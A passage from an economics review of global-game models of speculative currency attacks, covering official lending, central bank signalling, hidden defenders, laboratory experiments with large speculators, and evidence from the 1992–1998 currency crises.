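The official lender's information matters because creditors must be able to count on the loan at the point where the country needs it. Suppose the lender is much worse informed than the creditors and lends only if it thinks the country has at least a 40% chance of surviving. It then lends 60% of the time at the critical state θ*, which is κ − 0.6a. A potential loan of 0.1 lowers the critical state to 0.34, and one of 0.2 lowers it to 0.28. If the lender were well informed, the same loans would lower it to 0.30 and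 0.20. A private creditor with a tenth of the debt and poor information makes no difference, because his money replaces that of small creditors, while the official lender's money adds to it.

Critics of such loans worry about moral hazard, the risk that a government will avoid painful reforms if it expects a rescue. Both Corsetti, Guimaraes and Roubini and Morris and Shin (2006), in *Catalytic finance*, find that a rescue can instead strengthen a government's reason to reform. The example allows for both effects. Suppose a costly reform raises θ by 0.1, and the official lender can offer a loan of 0.1:

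| Strength before reform | Without the loan | With the loan |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Fails even if the government reforms | Survives only if the government reforms |
| 0.32 | Survives only if the government reforms | Survives even if the government does not reform |

The loan gives the weaker country a reason to reform, because without the loan its effort would be wasted, but it removes the stronger country's reason to reform. The lender can restore that reason by making the loan conditional on reform.

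According to *Doing More With Less* (2020), which draws on Morris and Shin's model, catalytic finance works if IMF lending, government reform and private lending are strategic complements, meaning that more of one increases the incentive for the others. The paper also reports that empirical studies have reached different conclusions about whether IMF programmes attract private money.

One reason could be that a loan also gives creditors information. The example assumed that they learn nothing about θ from the official lender's decision, but a request for help may show them that the country is weak enough to need it.

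### When a defence reveals who needs it

*Signaling in a Global Game* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2006) examines this problem for a policymaker such as a central bank. The bank knows θ exactly and moves before a continuum of small traders. It can raise the cost of attacking above its normal level t, for example by raising interest rates. This costs the bank C, which rises with the size of the increase. Every trader sees the resulting cost of attacking and also has a private signal of θ. If the peg survives an attack of size A, it is worth θ − A to the bank. If it falls, it is worth nothing, and the bank still bears the cost C.

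If the bank had to set the cost of an attack before learning θ, speculators would learn nothing from its choice. The peg would fall for θ up to 1 minus that cost, so a higher cost would always make the peg safer. But a bank that knows θ will not raise the cost in every state. A very weak bank would have to spend more than the peg is worth, and a very strong one faces little or no attack. An increase therefore suggests that the bank's strength is somewhere in between.

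Suppose the normal cost is 0.4, signals are spread evenly within 0.1 of θ, and raising the cost of attack by any amount costs the bank the same amount. In one equilibrium, the traders attack if their signals are below 0.62, whatever the bank does, just as they would if the cost were fixed at 0.4. The bank gains nothing by raising the cost, so it never does, and the peg falls for θ up to 0.6. If the bank did unexpectedly raise the cost, the traders would think a collapse more likely, by enough to offset the higher cost of attacking.

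In another equilibrium, nobody attacks if the bank raises the cost to 0.7. This costs the bank 0.3, so it is not worth doing if θ is below 0.3. It is not worth doing if the attack would otherwise be smaller than 0.3 either. To find the range in which the bank intervenes, write θ₁ and θ₂ for its ends and x* for the signal below which traders attack when they see no intervention. The equilibrium conditions give

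θ₁ = C,

θ₂ = θ₁ + σ[F⁻¹(1 − tθ₁/(1 − t)) − F⁻¹(θ₁)],

x* = θ₂ + σF⁻¹(θ₁).

Here θ₁ = 0.3, θ₂ = 0.4 and x* = 0.36. A trader whose signal is 0.36 knows that θ is between 0.26 and 0.46. Since the bank has not intervened, she can also rule out everything between 0.3 and 0.4. That leaves an interval of length 0.04 where the peg falls and one of length 0.06 where it survives. The chance of success is therefore 40%, which is just enough for her to attack.

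| Strength of the peg, θ | If traders ignore the policy | If traders stop attacking at a cost of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Everyone attacks, peg falls | Everyone attacks, peg falls |
| 0.35 | Everyone attacks, peg falls | Bank intervenes, nobody attacks |
| 0.42 | Everyone attacks, peg falls | 20% attack, peg survives |
| 0.50 | Everyone attacks, peg falls | Nobody attacks |
| 0.65 | 35% attack, peg survives | Nobody attacks |

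A bank at 0.50 spends nothing in either equilibrium, but its peg survives only in the second. In that equilibrium, traders know that weaker banks would have intervened, so they take its inaction as a sign of strength.

The traders could stop attacking at a cost other than 0.7. If they stop at 0.5, the bank needs to spend only 0.1, and the peg falls only for θ up to 0.1. Any threshold for θ above 0 and up to 0.6 is possible, depending on what increase the traders treat as enough. The bank cannot choose among these equilibria. If the traders are waiting for 0.7, raising the cost to 0.6 spends money without stopping the attack, and raising it to 0.8 spends more than necessary. Angeletos and colleagues call this a policy trap.

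As private signals become more precise (σ shrinks), θ₂ approaches θ₁, so the bank hardly ever intervenes in any of the equilibria. The equilibria then look the same to someone who watches only the bank's policy, but the strength at which the peg falls still differs between them.

A precise public signal can also create multiple equilibria, but the source of the multiplicity here is different. The equilibria survive when Angeletos and colleagues let each trader see the policy with a small private error, even in a version where no trader can rule out any policy or any strength of the peg. The policy also doesn't have to affect the cost of attacking. A bank could achieve the same result by visibly wasting money, if traders took this as a reason not to attack.

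### Why a speculator's first move is easier to interpret

When a large speculator moves first, there is only one trigger equilibrium if he is much better or much worse informed than the small traders. Yet, like a large player who wants the regime to survive, he makes a costly move that others see and interpret. The two differ mainly in what they get from the move itself.

A speculator's short position pays whenever the peg falls, even if it would have fallen without him. No peg is too weak for him to attack, so he attacks on all signals below one cutoff. His attack can only make a small trader think the peg is weaker. The central bank's measure has no such direct reward and is worthwhile only if it reduces an attack that would have cost the bank more, so the strongest banks do not use it. Traders who see it can therefore infer both that the peg is not hopeless and that the bank is worried.

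The two players' interests also affect whether small traders can ignore their moves. The speculator attacks pegs he can break alone, however the small traders respond, so they cannot treat his attack as meaningless. The bank raises the cost of attacking only if it expects the traders to attack less as a result. If they plan to ignore the increase, the bank never makes it, so they never see evidence that they are wrong.

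The speculator either attacks or stays out, while the bank can choose among many levels of t. Each affordable level can support its own equilibrium, so the range of choices explains how many equilibria there are. It doesn't explain why there is more than one, because both equilibria in the table would remain even if the bank could choose only 0.4 or 0.7.

Having many small attackers is also essential. Angeletos and colleagues note that a single attacker with all the money and a nearly exact signal would break any peg with θ below 1, whatever the bank's policy.

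The equilibrium with a large speculator is unique only among trigger strategies, but a similar restriction on the bank would not always leave a single equilibrium. If the errors in traders' signals are unbounded, as with normal errors, there are also equilibria in which every bank above some strength raises the cost of attacking to the same level. Traders then attack if and only if the cost is below that level, whatever their signals. With bounded errors these equilibria disappear, because traders with very high signals would never attack, even at a lower cost, so the strongest banks have no reason to raise it.

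### Which banks gain from a stronger signal

Lukyanov asks how the bank's welfare differs across these equilibria. He assumes that signals are spread evenly within σ of θ and that raising the cost of attack from t to t′ costs the bank ½(t′ − t)². The end points of the intervention range are then

θ₁ = ½(t′ − t)² and θ₂ = 2σ + [1 − 2σ/(1 − t)]θ₁.

He compares an equilibrium with a given t′ to one in which traders require a higher t′. If σ is at or below (1 − t)/(2t), no bank is better off with the higher t′, and banks that intervene or face an attack are worse off. If σ is larger, banks that intervene are still worse off because they pay more, but banks that are just too strong to intervene are better off because traders who see no intervention attack less.

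With t = 0.4, σ has to be above 0.75 for anyone to gain. A trader's signal could then be wrong by three quarters of the range in which an attack can matter. The banks that gain also have θ above 1, so their pegs would survive even if everyone attacked, and they benefit only because a smaller attack is less costly to them. The result is more relevant in practice when attacking is already expensive, because at t = 0.8, σ only has to be above 0.125.

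Lukyanov's formulas also allow t′ to be greater than 1, but those equilibria cannot exist. At any cost above 1, traders would lose money even from a successful attack, so a bank could stop them by raising the cost just past 1 and would never pay for more. His comparison holds for t′ up to 1, but it compares different expectations among traders and does not show how far a bank should raise interest rates.

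### A defender whom the traders cannot see

A bank or a friendly investor might instead defend the peg secretly, by buying the currency while others sell it. Lukyanov and Yosifov (2026), in *Defense Feedback and Global-Game Selection*, show that secret defense need not restore the single equilibrium, even though traders see nothing and so have no signal to interpret.

In this model, small traders hold all the speculative funds, and one large defender can absorb an amount λ of their sales. He sees a private signal and chooses at the same time as they do. He earns 1 if the peg survives and pays c if he defends it. Without his help, the peg falls if its strength θ is at most b. With his help, it falls only if θ is at most a. His defence changes the outcome only if θ is between a and b, so he defends when his signal is in the middle range and stays out when it is very low or very high.

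If defending is too expensive, he never does it. Let s be the standard deviation of his beliefs about θ after he sees his signal. The range from a to b is always narrower than λ, so the chance that his help matters is always less than

2Φ(λ/(2s)) − 1.

If c is at least this large, the usual unique equilibrium remains, provided that the prior is diffuse enough. When c is lower, the defender's behaviour can support more than one set of expectations. Lukyanov and Yosifov construct an example in which the shared prior is almost flat, the defender can absorb 0.8, defending costs 0.71 and attacking costs 0.919. It has exactly three equilibria in which all small traders use the same cutoff:

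| Small traders attack below | Peg falls without defence up to | Peg falls despite defence up to | Defender acts on signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.943 | 0.004 | −0.620 | −0.487 to −0.129 |
| −0.560 | 0.044 | −0.437 | −0.236 to −0.157 |
| −0.413 | 0.081 | −0.360 | None |

In this game, a peg with θ below zero can survive if the defender acts. At θ = −0.3, the defender saves it about 58% of the time in the first equilibrium, 12% in the second and never in the third.

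Each set of expectations is self-fulfilling. If the traders are cautious, few of them attack even a very weak peg, so the defender can rescue pegs over a wide range of θ. His help is then likely enough to matter that he is willing to bear the cost, which justifies the traders' caution. If they are bolder, the number who attack rises quickly as the peg weakens. This uses up more of his capacity, and the range he can rescue shrinks from 0.62 to 0.44. Even on the most favourable signal, his help now has only a 68% chance of mattering, less than the 71% he needs, so he stays out and the traders are right to be bold.

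In Corsetti and colleagues' simultaneous game, the large speculator becomes more willing to attack whenever the small traders do. In a game with a large defender, bolder traders can make him either start defending or give up, depending on his signal. That game is therefore not supermodular, and Corsetti and colleagues' uniqueness proof does not apply. A large player who acts only when the regime is of intermediate strength can create several equilibria, even if nobody sees him act.

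Lukyanov and Yosifov used computer arithmetic with guaranteed error bounds to prove that there are exactly three such equilibria. The count stays the same for small changes in the costs, the defender's capacity and the precision of the signals. There are at least three whenever defending costs between 0.70 and 0.72 and attacking costs between 0.909 and 0.929. They do not rule out equilibria in which small traders use different cutoffs or none. They chose the numbers to prove that several equilibria are possible, not to match a real currency, and an attack that costs more than 90% of what it could earn is unusual. Hidden defence does not always lead to several equilibria. Lukyanov and Yosifov cite a model by Jann and Schottmüller in which a defender secretly chooses how much to spend against a finite number of attackers, and the equilibrium is unique if there are enough attackers.

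## Laboratory tests

In a laboratory, an experimenter can set the strength of the peg, choose each player's funds and signal, and run the same attack with and without a large player. The players are usually students competing for small sums, so the results are better evidence of how people coordinate than of how fund managers trade.

### Equal players

Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004), in *The Theory of Global Games on Test*, ran the first experiment of this kind, with no large player. An earlier version, *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture* (2002), describes the design. In groups of 15, students chose between a safe payment and an attack that paid Y if enough of them joined and nothing otherwise. A higher Y also reduced the number of attackers needed. In some sessions everyone saw Y, and in others each student saw a private signal within 10 points of it.

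In most sessions, the results were:

| | Safe payment 20 | Safe payment 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Cutoff signal in the private-information equilibrium | 41.8 | 66.0 |
| Attacks succeeded above about, private signals | 44.2 | 54.7 |
| Attacks succeeded above about, everyone saw Y | 40.5 | 52.8 |

When everyone sees Y, both "everybody attacks" and "nobody attacks" are equilibria at any Y between the safe payment and 76. The students nevertheless settled quickly on one cutoff, and cutoffs varied no more across these sessions than across sessions with private signals. A higher safe payment made students more cautious, as the theory predicts, but raised their cutoff by only 10 to 12 points instead of the theoretical 24.

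### Adding a large player

Arikawa, Suzuki-Löffelholz and Taketa (2005), in *Experimental Analysis on the Role of A Large Speculator in Currency Crises*, ran an experiment to test Corsetti and colleagues' simultaneous game. In October 2005, 70 students at Waseda University in Tokyo made 100 choices each. For half of these, they played in groups of ten equal players. For the other half, each group of ten split into two groups of five, in which four players counted as one attacker each and the fifth counted as six. Every group therefore had a total strength of ten. The computer picked a new large player at random in every round.

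Staying out paid 1,000 units of experimental money, worth 10 yen. Attacking paid 3,000 if the attack succeeded and nothing if it failed, so the cost of attack, t, was one third. The computer drew Y from the range 30 to 90, and each player saw a private signal within 10 points of it. The large player's signal was no more precise than anyone else's, so the experiment tests the effect of size alone.

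An attack needed a strength of at least 20 − Y/4 to succeed. At Y = 40 it needed all ten, and at Y = 56 the large player could succeed alone. The peg weakens as Y rises, so a high signal favours attacking. One sentence in the paper mistakenly describes a high Y as good fundamentals.

Arikawa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to all 7,000 choices. The log-odds that a student attacked were

−10.380 + 0.180 × signal + 1.103 (if the group had a large player) + 0.711 (if the student was that player).

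All four coefficients were significant at the 0.1% level. Setting the log-odds to zero gives the signal at which half of the students attacked:

| | Half attacked at a signal of | Share attacking at a signal of 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Player in a group of ten equals | 57.7 | 38% |
| Small player with a large player present | 51.5 | 65% |
| Large player | 47.6 | 79% |

The large player's presence moved the small players' halfway point by about 6 points. Each 4-point change in Y changes the strength needed for a successful attack by one, so the small players were willing to attack pegs that needed about one and a half more attackers.

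The precise-information formulas predict a shift of about 5 to 8 points in Y. With t = 1/3 and a large player who has 60% of the funds, the critical state rises from 0.667 to between 0.80 and 0.87, and one unit of θ corresponds to 40 points of Y. This estimate is crude because the formulas assume nearly exact signals and a continuum of small traders, while the experiment had only four small players and signals that could be wrong by 10 points in either direction.

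The equilibrium conditions for these groups and this amount of noise allow a closer comparison. A player at the cutoff considers every Y within 10 points of her signal equally likely. For each one, the binomial distribution gives the chance that enough others will attack, and she is indifferent when her overall chance of success is one third. Solving these conditions numerically gives:

| | Calculated equilibrium cutoff | Observed halfway point |
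|---|---|---|
| Player in a group of ten equals | 48.2 | 57.7 |
| Small player with a large player present | 43.0 | 51.5 |
| Large player | 42.3 | 47.6 |

The calculated shift for small players is 5.3 points, close to the observed 6.1. The levels fit much less well. Students in every role were more cautious than in equilibrium. If everyone had used the observed halfway points as cutoffs, a small player with a signal of 51.5 would have had about a 55% chance of success, though she needed only 33%.

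This caution can also explain why the large players were bolder than the small ones. In equilibrium the two groups' cutoffs are less than a point apart, but the observed gap was 4 points. A large player who expects the small players to use a cutoff of 51.5 does best to attack on signals above about 46.3, which is close to what the large players did. Others' hesitation is less of a risk for him than for a small player because he supplies most of the attack himself.

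### Fewer people to coordinate

The groups with a large player also had five people instead of ten. Heinemann and colleagues describe earlier experiments by Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil on games in which everyone gains if all take a risk together. Pairs took the risk together even in unfavourable conditions, while groups of 14 to 16 did so only after coordinating well in other games. The Waseda students may therefore have become bolder partly because each had to worry about four other people instead of nine.

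In groups this small, the number of players affects the predicted cutoff. If the five players were equal and each counted as two attackers, the equilibrium cutoff would be about 46.1, compared with 48.2 for ten equal players. So about 2 points of the predicted 5.3-point shift come from having fewer people, and about 3 points from giving one of them most of the funds. Arikawa and colleagues did not run groups of five equal players, so the observed shift cannot be divided in the same way. This problem does not arise in Corsetti and colleagues' model, because it has a continuum of small traders with or without a large one.

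The comparison between large and small players avoids the problem because both were in groups of five. It supports the prediction that a large player attacks more readily than a small one, but the theory's more distinctive claim is that a large player's presence changes how the small players behave.

### Arrival and departure

Forty of the students played first without a large player and then with one, while the other 30 played in the opposite order. The coefficient on the large player's presence was 1.728 in the first order and 0.475 in the second. Dividing each by the signal coefficient for the same order gives shifts of 8.1 and 3.1 points. Arikawa and colleagues concluded that a large speculator's arrival emboldens small traders more than his departure calms them.

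They suggested that this might be a house-money effect, in which people take more risks with money they have just won. By the second half of the experiment, students had earned 840 or 911 yen on average, depending on the order. If the winnings made them bolder, this would increase the measured effect of a large player who arrived in the second half and reduce the measured effect of one who left.

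But extra boldness in the second half should then appear in both kinds of group, and it barely did in the groups of ten:

| | Half attacked at, when played first | Half attacked at, when played second |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal players | 58.0 | 57.1 |
| Small players with a large player present | 54.0 | 49.9 |

House money alone cannot explain why the difference was about one point without a large player and four with one. Habit does not explain it either, because students used to cautious groups of ten became the boldest small players when the large player arrived.

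Experience can carry over from one half of an experiment to the next. In an experiment without a large player, Heinemann and colleagues found that students who had first played with the high safe payment later used cutoffs about 5 points lower with the low one. They suggested that coordinating close to the safe payment in the first half may have increased the students' trust in one another.

Chance differences between the students may also have contributed to the asymmetry, since the 40 students formed only four groups of ten and the 30 formed three. Students saw how their group behaved after every round, so choices within a group were not independent. A regression that treats all 7,000 choices as separate observations therefore overstates how certain the results are, especially when comparing four groups with three. The main finding is more reliable than the asymmetry because the large player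 emboldened the small players in both orders.

The published article, Taketa, Suzuki-Löffelholz and Arikawa (2009), *Experimental analysis on the role of a large speculator in currency crises*, also reports both findings. It states the second in terms of the probability that an attack succeeds, which rises more when the large speculator enters than it falls when he leaves. If this is right, restricting a large speculator's positions would calm a market less than his arrival had unsettled it.

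### Players who wanted to win

A pilot with ten students, reported in *A Preliminary Experiment on the Role of A Large Speculator* (Arikawa and colleagues, 2005), had given weaker results. Small players again attacked more readily when a large player was present, with a shift of about 5 points. But the large players were no bolder than the small ones, with a coefficient of −0.114 that was far from significant.

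When asked about this, some students said they had wanted to be the top trader. A large player could often make everyone else's attack fail by staying out. This paid him 10 yen, less than a successful attack would have, but it put him ahead of the attackers, who earned nothing.

These students happened to become large players only in the later rounds. When Arikawa and colleagues kept only the first three rounds with a large player, that player's coefficient rose to 2.399 and was significant at the 5% level. This is weak evidence because those rounds contain just 30 choices by large players, and the researchers selected them after seeing the results. For the main experiment, they planned to tell participants to concentrate on their own profit. This instruction makes the experiment a better test of the model, but a real fund manager whose investors compare him with his rivals might also care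 about his ranking.

### Attacks in continuous time

In *Speculative attacks*, Cheung and Friedman (2009) let players attack and withdraw whenever they liked. Groups of 4 to 11 students at the University of California, Santa Cruz, played 90-second periods. Players earned points at a rate of 100 per full period while they stayed out, and nothing while they attacked. When an attack succeeded, everyone attacking at that moment received a bonus of 100 points. The strength of the peg began at 110% of the group's total funds, too high for any attack to succeed, then fell steadily to a lower level and stayed there.

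In some periods, one player counted as three or five ordinary players, which gave that player between 23% and 45% of the funds, depending on the group. The peg fell only if players used at least half of the total funds to attack it, so the large player could never break it alone.

In one period, the large player had a weight of 5 in a group of nine people, and nobody could see the peg's strength or the size of the attack. Several small players attacked after about 20 seconds, but their attack soon faded. They tried again at 41 seconds, when the peg was much weaker, and succeeded at 45.5 seconds when the large player joined them. The attackers earned about 190 points each. One student who gave up just before the end earned 89, less than those who never attacked.

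Attacks succeeded in 233 of the 344 periods in which success was possible. In the sessions that included periods with a large player, the reported counts imply that attacks succeeded in 127 of 151 periods with him (84%) and 27 of 47 without him (57%). Cheung and Friedman estimated that his presence shortened the time to success by almost 30%, after allowing for differences in information and the path of the peg.

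This experiment avoids the group-size problem in the Waseda design. The number of people stayed the same within a session, and one of them received more weight. The peg's strength was a fraction of the group's total funds, so the large player's extra money did not automatically make the peg easier to break. The result therefore independently supports the claim that a large player helps a group coordinate.

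### Why more size and information made no difference

Cheung and Friedman found no significant difference between a large player with a weight of 5 and one with a weight of 3. They also found no significant effect of giving the large player better information, although in 48 periods he alone could see the peg's strength. These findings seem to contradict Corsetti and colleagues' model, in which both size and relative precision make the peg more fragile when signals are precise.

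The conflict is weaker than it looks, because attacking was cheap in this experiment. A student who attacked for nine seconds before succeeding gave up 10 points for a bonus of 100, which corresponds roughly to t = 0.1. With so low a cost, small traders alone should already break pegs of strength up to 0.9, which leaves little room for a large player to add anything:

| Change, with t = 0.1 | Largest increase in the critical state |
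|---|---|
| Adding a large player with 30% of the funds | 0.030 |
| Raising his share from 30% to 42% | 0.013 |
| Improving his relative precision, with a 30% share | 0.008 |

These figures are only a guide because they come from the precise-information formulas, which describe a single simultaneous attack. Still, effects of about one hundredth would be very hard to detect in 151 periods. Even if the large speculator moved first and everyone followed him, the critical state could rise only to 1. The experiment therefore does not show that size and information would be unimportant when attacking is expensive.

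The strong effect of the large player's mere presence is harder to reconcile with the formulas. In groups of equal players, when the peg's strength fell to 75% of the total funds, only about 20% of attacks succeeded if students could see neither the peg nor the size of the attack, compared with more than 70% if they could see both. In the model, nearly all attacks would succeed at that strength with such a low cost of attacking. The students were evidently much worse at coordinating than the model's traders, so a large player could help more.

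Seeing the total attack also helped groups succeed sooner. In the sessions with large players, it shortened the time to success by an estimated 36% in groups without a large player. A large player alone shortened it by 29%, and the two together by 42%. Seeing the attack therefore sped up groups with a large player too, as the signalling effect would suggest, but by less than it sped up groups without one. The difference between the two gains was only marginally significant.

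Cheung and Friedman also tried to test Bannier's prediction that the large player's effect reverses with market sentiment. They treated a weak peg as a pessimistic market and a strong one as an optimistic market, and compared how often ordinary players started to attack. The evidence was mixed. The test was loose, because Bannier's result concerns what traders believe before they receive their signals, and a peg can be weak without anyone expecting it to be.

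### Did the large player go last?

In the two-period game, the large trader moves first so that others will follow. Cheung and Friedman concluded that the large players in their experiment instead followed others. After a small player joined an attack, it was still short by 5.25 ordinary players on average, compared with 3.70 after a large player joined.

These figures include the joining player's own weight in the attack, which makes the large player seem to join later than he did. He counted as at least three ordinary players, so the attack must have been at least 6.7 ordinary players short of success before he joined. Before a small player joined, it was 6.25 short. Total funds also differed between periods, so neither comparison shows clearly who tended to go first.

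A late attack by the large player would not contradict the theory. The large trader in the two-period game can attack early at no extra cost and cannot withdraw, whereas in the experiment every second of attacking cost money and anyone who joined early could leave. A large player therefore had good reason to wait until his weight was enough to make the attack succeed, and attacking early committed him to very little.

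### Seeing earlier moves

Duffy and Ochs (2012), in *Equilibrium selection in static and dynamic entry games*, tested whether watching others makes equal players bolder. Groups of ten students played a game similar to Heinemann and colleagues', and everyone knew Y. In one version they all chose at once, and in another they had ten rounds to attack, saw how many had already attacked, and could not withdraw after attacking.

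In the second version, each attack makes it easier for later attackers to succeed. If delay has a small cost, players who reason backwards from the last round should all attack immediately whenever a successful attack pays more than staying out. With a safe payment of 20, they should attack at any Y above 20. But Duffy and Ochs found similar cutoffs in both versions, so letting players move first and be seen did not solve the coordination problem, even though attacks were irreversible.

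Duffy and Ochs's experiment did not test the large trader's signalling, because it had no large player and players could learn nothing about Y from an attack. *The effect of endogenous timing on coordination under asymmetric information* (Brindisi, Çelen and Hyndman, 2014) studies a game in which an early move does give information about the state. One of two privately informed players can invest immediately and so persuade a less optimistic partner to follow. The paper distinguishes two reasons for the partner to follow: the investment is evidence about the state, and the partner is reassured that someone has already invested. Only the second reason applied to Duffy and Ochs's players.

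Seeing earlier moves can also make outcomes less predictable. Cheung and Friedman cite an experiment by Costain, Heinemann and Ockenfels in which traders moved one after another. Over a range of fundamentals, some attacks drew in most traders and succeeded while others failed.

### Did students reason as the theory assumes?

With equal players and very precise signals, global-game theory makes the same prediction as the simple rule of treating every share of others attacking as equally likely, so an experiment with equal players cannot distinguish the two. *An experimental test of the global-game selection in coordination games* (Heinemann, 2024) therefore used unequal players, for whom the predictions differ. The simple rule predicted individual choices better than the global-game prediction, which did poorly and even got the direction of the effect wrong for some changes in the game. Models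 in which players think only a few steps ahead also did better than the global-game prediction.

The simple rule also predicts a shift in the Waseda experiment. Suppose a student takes her signal as the true Y and thinks that any number of the other players is equally likely to attack, with each player equally likely to be among them. She then attacks if her signal is at least 52 in a group of ten equals, or at least 44 as a small player in a group with a large one. This predicted shift of 8 points compares with 5.3 in the equilibrium calculation and 6.1 in the experiment. The Waseda students may therefore have become bolder for a simpler reason than the one in Corsetti and colleagues' model, namely that an attack needed fewer people's decisions to succeed when the group was smaller and one person held most of the funds.

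## Evidence from currency crises

In a real crisis, unlike in a laboratory, nobody knows θ, traders keep their positions secret, and the attack happens only once. To show that a large trader led the attack, a researcher would have to know when each trader sold, what the large trader knew at the time, and whether the others sold because the large trader did or because they had seen the same bad news.

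The order of trades is the easiest of these to observe, but it proves little by itself. In the simultaneous game, small traders are more willing to attack because they expect the large trader to attack, so his trades need not come before theirs. In Li and Milne's game, he can make a collapse happen sooner and still attack last. A trader who sells first may also simply have read the news faster than others.

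### The dispute over 1992 and 1997

In September 1992, Finland, Italy and Britain gave up their exchange-rate pegs. Soros's Quantum Fund gained 25% that month, and Corsetti, Pesenti and Roubini cite calculations by Fung and Hsieh in which a bet against the pound explains the gain. The profit shows that the fund attacked, but not that the pound would have survived without it. Economists generally agree that the pound was overvalued, and small traders can break a weak enough peg without a large one.

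The International Monetary Fund studied the role of hedge funds in this crisis and in the Asian crisis of 1997. Its report, *Hedge Funds and Financial Market Dynamics* (Jansen, Mathieson and colleagues, 1998), found some evidence that the funds led the attacks of 1992, apparently in response to weak fundamentals, but concluded that they followed other investors in 1997. According to Bjønnes and colleagues, however, Tabellini had argued in 1994 that large players also moved last in 1992–93, because they wanted to earn high interest rates while they waited.

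Corsetti, Pesenti and Roubini used the IMF's own figures for Thailand to challenge its conclusion about 1997. Hedge funds had sold about $7 billion of baht short, a quarter of the Bank of Thailand's $28 billion in outstanding forward contracts at the end of July. They sold some of it in February and most of it in May, and the peg fell in July. Corsetti, Pesenti and Roubini thought it plausible that the funds had moved first and other investors had followed.

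The same figures fit the IMF's view almost as well. In one week of May, the central bank sold about $15 billion to defend the peg, so many other traders were probably attacking at the same time as the funds. It is also unclear how much those traders could see. The bank intervened through forward contracts that it did not disclose until August, after the peg had collapsed, so its accounts did not show the size of the attack while it was happening. If other traders followed the funds, they must have relied on rumours or on what their own banks told them.

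Corsetti, Pesenti and Roubini also compared the weekly values of four large hedge funds with the exchange rate of the baht. All four funds gained when the baht weakened, after allowing for the yen and, for three of them, American share prices. This is good evidence that the funds had bet against the baht. But for three of the funds, the comparison covers February to July 1997, which includes the collapse, so it cannot show how long beforehand they placed their bets.

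### Pressure on other currencies

Estimates of short positions in five episodes vary widely:

| Currency | Estimated short positions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Thai baht, 1997 | $5–7 billion, hedge funds | Peg fell |
| Malaysian ringgit, 1997 | Under $1 billion, twelve hedge funds | Currency fell |
| Hong Kong dollar, 1998 | About $10 billion, hedge funds and similar traders | Peg survived |
| Australian dollar, 1998 | About $10 billion, hedge funds and similar traders | Floating currency fell |
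| South African rand, 1998 | $8–9 billion, all traders | Currency fell by 25% |

In Malaysia, where the government blamed hedge funds, Brown, Goetzmann and Park found no relation between the positions of ten large currency funds and the value of the ringgit. But they did not have the funds' actual positions and inferred them from returns. Corsetti, Pesenti and Roubini point out that this method implies a short position of more than $200 billion in February 1996, far more than Malaysia produced in a year at the time. Errors of that size could easily hide a real relation.

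Hong Kong's government accused hedge funds of a "double play" because they had bet against both the currency and the stock market. If the government defended the peg by letting interest rates rise, share prices would fall and the funds would profit from their bets against shares. If it kept interest rates low, the peg might fail and they would profit from their bets against the currency. The government raised interest rates and bought about $15 billion of shares and futures in two weeks, and the peg survived.

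A large trader's attack on a currency peg is less informative if the trader is making a double play, in which it also profits from falling share prices. Such a trader may attack even when it expects the peg to survive, and small traders who know this have less reason to follow. The evidence that funds planned a double play is limited. Corsetti, Pesenti and Roubini examined the values of four funds and found that only one gained significantly both when Hong Kong's interest rates rose and when its share prices fell. They also note that an investor who simply thought Hong Kong's economy was weak would have made the same two bets.

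The most direct evidence that large traders changed what others did comes from Australia. The Financial Stability Forum, an international group of financial authorities, collected reports from traders for a study published in April 2000. Some traders said that a few hedge funds had spread rumours of an attack and sold heavily when few others were trading, to scare off buyers. Exporters, who had regularly bought Australian dollars, stopped buying, and some began to sell. But this evidence is testimony from market participants rather than a record of trades, and the exporters could also see that the Asian crisis was getting worse.

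The Forum's study group covered six economies and agreed that large, concentrated positions can move small and medium-sized markets, but not that they had been decisive in 1998. Several members thought large traders had made the situation worse in several of the countries. Others found the evidence insufficient and thought such traders were unlikely to drive a market with strong fundamentals. The group also could not decide whether anyone had manipulated prices. In a follow-up, the Financial Stability Forum (2001) reported that leading currency traders had agreed on guidelines for good practice, but that efforts to make hedge funds disclose more had made little progress.

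The funds' results give some idea of how much they knew. Of the four funds, one gained more than 40% over 1997 and 1998, two roughly broke even, and one lost almost 40%. Some large funds reportedly lost money in late 1997 by betting on the Indonesian rupiah while most investors were selling it. So large traders were not always better informed, and others did not always follow them.

### What the largest traders report

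American law requires firms with more than $50 billion of foreign exchange contracts to report their currency positions to the Treasury every week. Wei and Kim (1997), in *The Big Players in the Foreign Exchange Market*, used these reports to test whether large traders know more than the market. If they do, the currencies they hold should tend to rise afterwards. Wei and Kim found no consistent sign of this. Larger positions, in either direction, did help to predict more volatile exchange rates, and Wei and Kim concluded that large traders act more on noise than on information.

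Corsetti, Pesenti and Roubini extended the data from 1996 to June 2000. Large traders tended to hold more of a currency in weeks when it was strong, but this could mean that they moved the price, reacted to it or knew something others did not. Their positions were poor forecasts of exchange rates. The pound, the Swiss franc and the yen tended to fall in the twelve weeks after large traders bought them, but for each currency the relation between purchases and later price changes had opposite signs in 1994–96 and 1997–2000.

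These results count against the idea that large traders are generally better informed, but they are weak evidence about speculative attacks. The Treasury publishes only totals, so if one fund sells yen and another buys the same amount, the net figure does not change. Most of the reporting firms are also banks, which trade largely for customers. On average they had contracts to buy $1,429 billion worth of yen and to sell $1,459 billion, and their net position was only about $20 billion. Above all, the reports give separate figures only for major currencies such as the yen and the pound, so they cannot show who attacked the baht or the ringgit.

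### Three attacks in Norway and one in Sweden

Bjønnes and colleagues had more suitable data. The central banks of Norway and Sweden collected weekly figures on how much currency banks had traded with foreign and local customers. An earlier version of the study, *'Large' vs. 'small' players* (Bjønnes, Holden and colleagues, 2007), cites central bank officials who thought the figures might cover 80–90% of all trading in the two currencies. The researchers treated foreigners as the large players and locals as the small ones.

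The evidence comes from four episodes. In December 1992, Norway gave up its peg after months of pressure, and the krone settled about 10% lower. In January 1997, speculators bet that the krone would rise, and it gained more than 5% against the German mark in two weeks. The last two episodes began in August 1998, when Russia stopped paying its debts and investors sold both the Norwegian and the Swedish currency.

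To find out who moved first, Bjønnes and colleagues used a Granger test. This asks whether one group's past trades help to predict the other group's trades, once the second group's own past trades are taken into account. The coefficients below show how much one group's trading changed in the week after the other group had traded one unit more, with p-values in brackets:

| Episode | Effect of locals' trades on foreigners' | Effect of foreigners' trades on locals' |
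|---|---|---|
| Norway 1992 | 0.208 (0.00) | 0.098 (0.71) |
| Norway 1997 | 0.184 (0.04) | −0.721 (0.11) |
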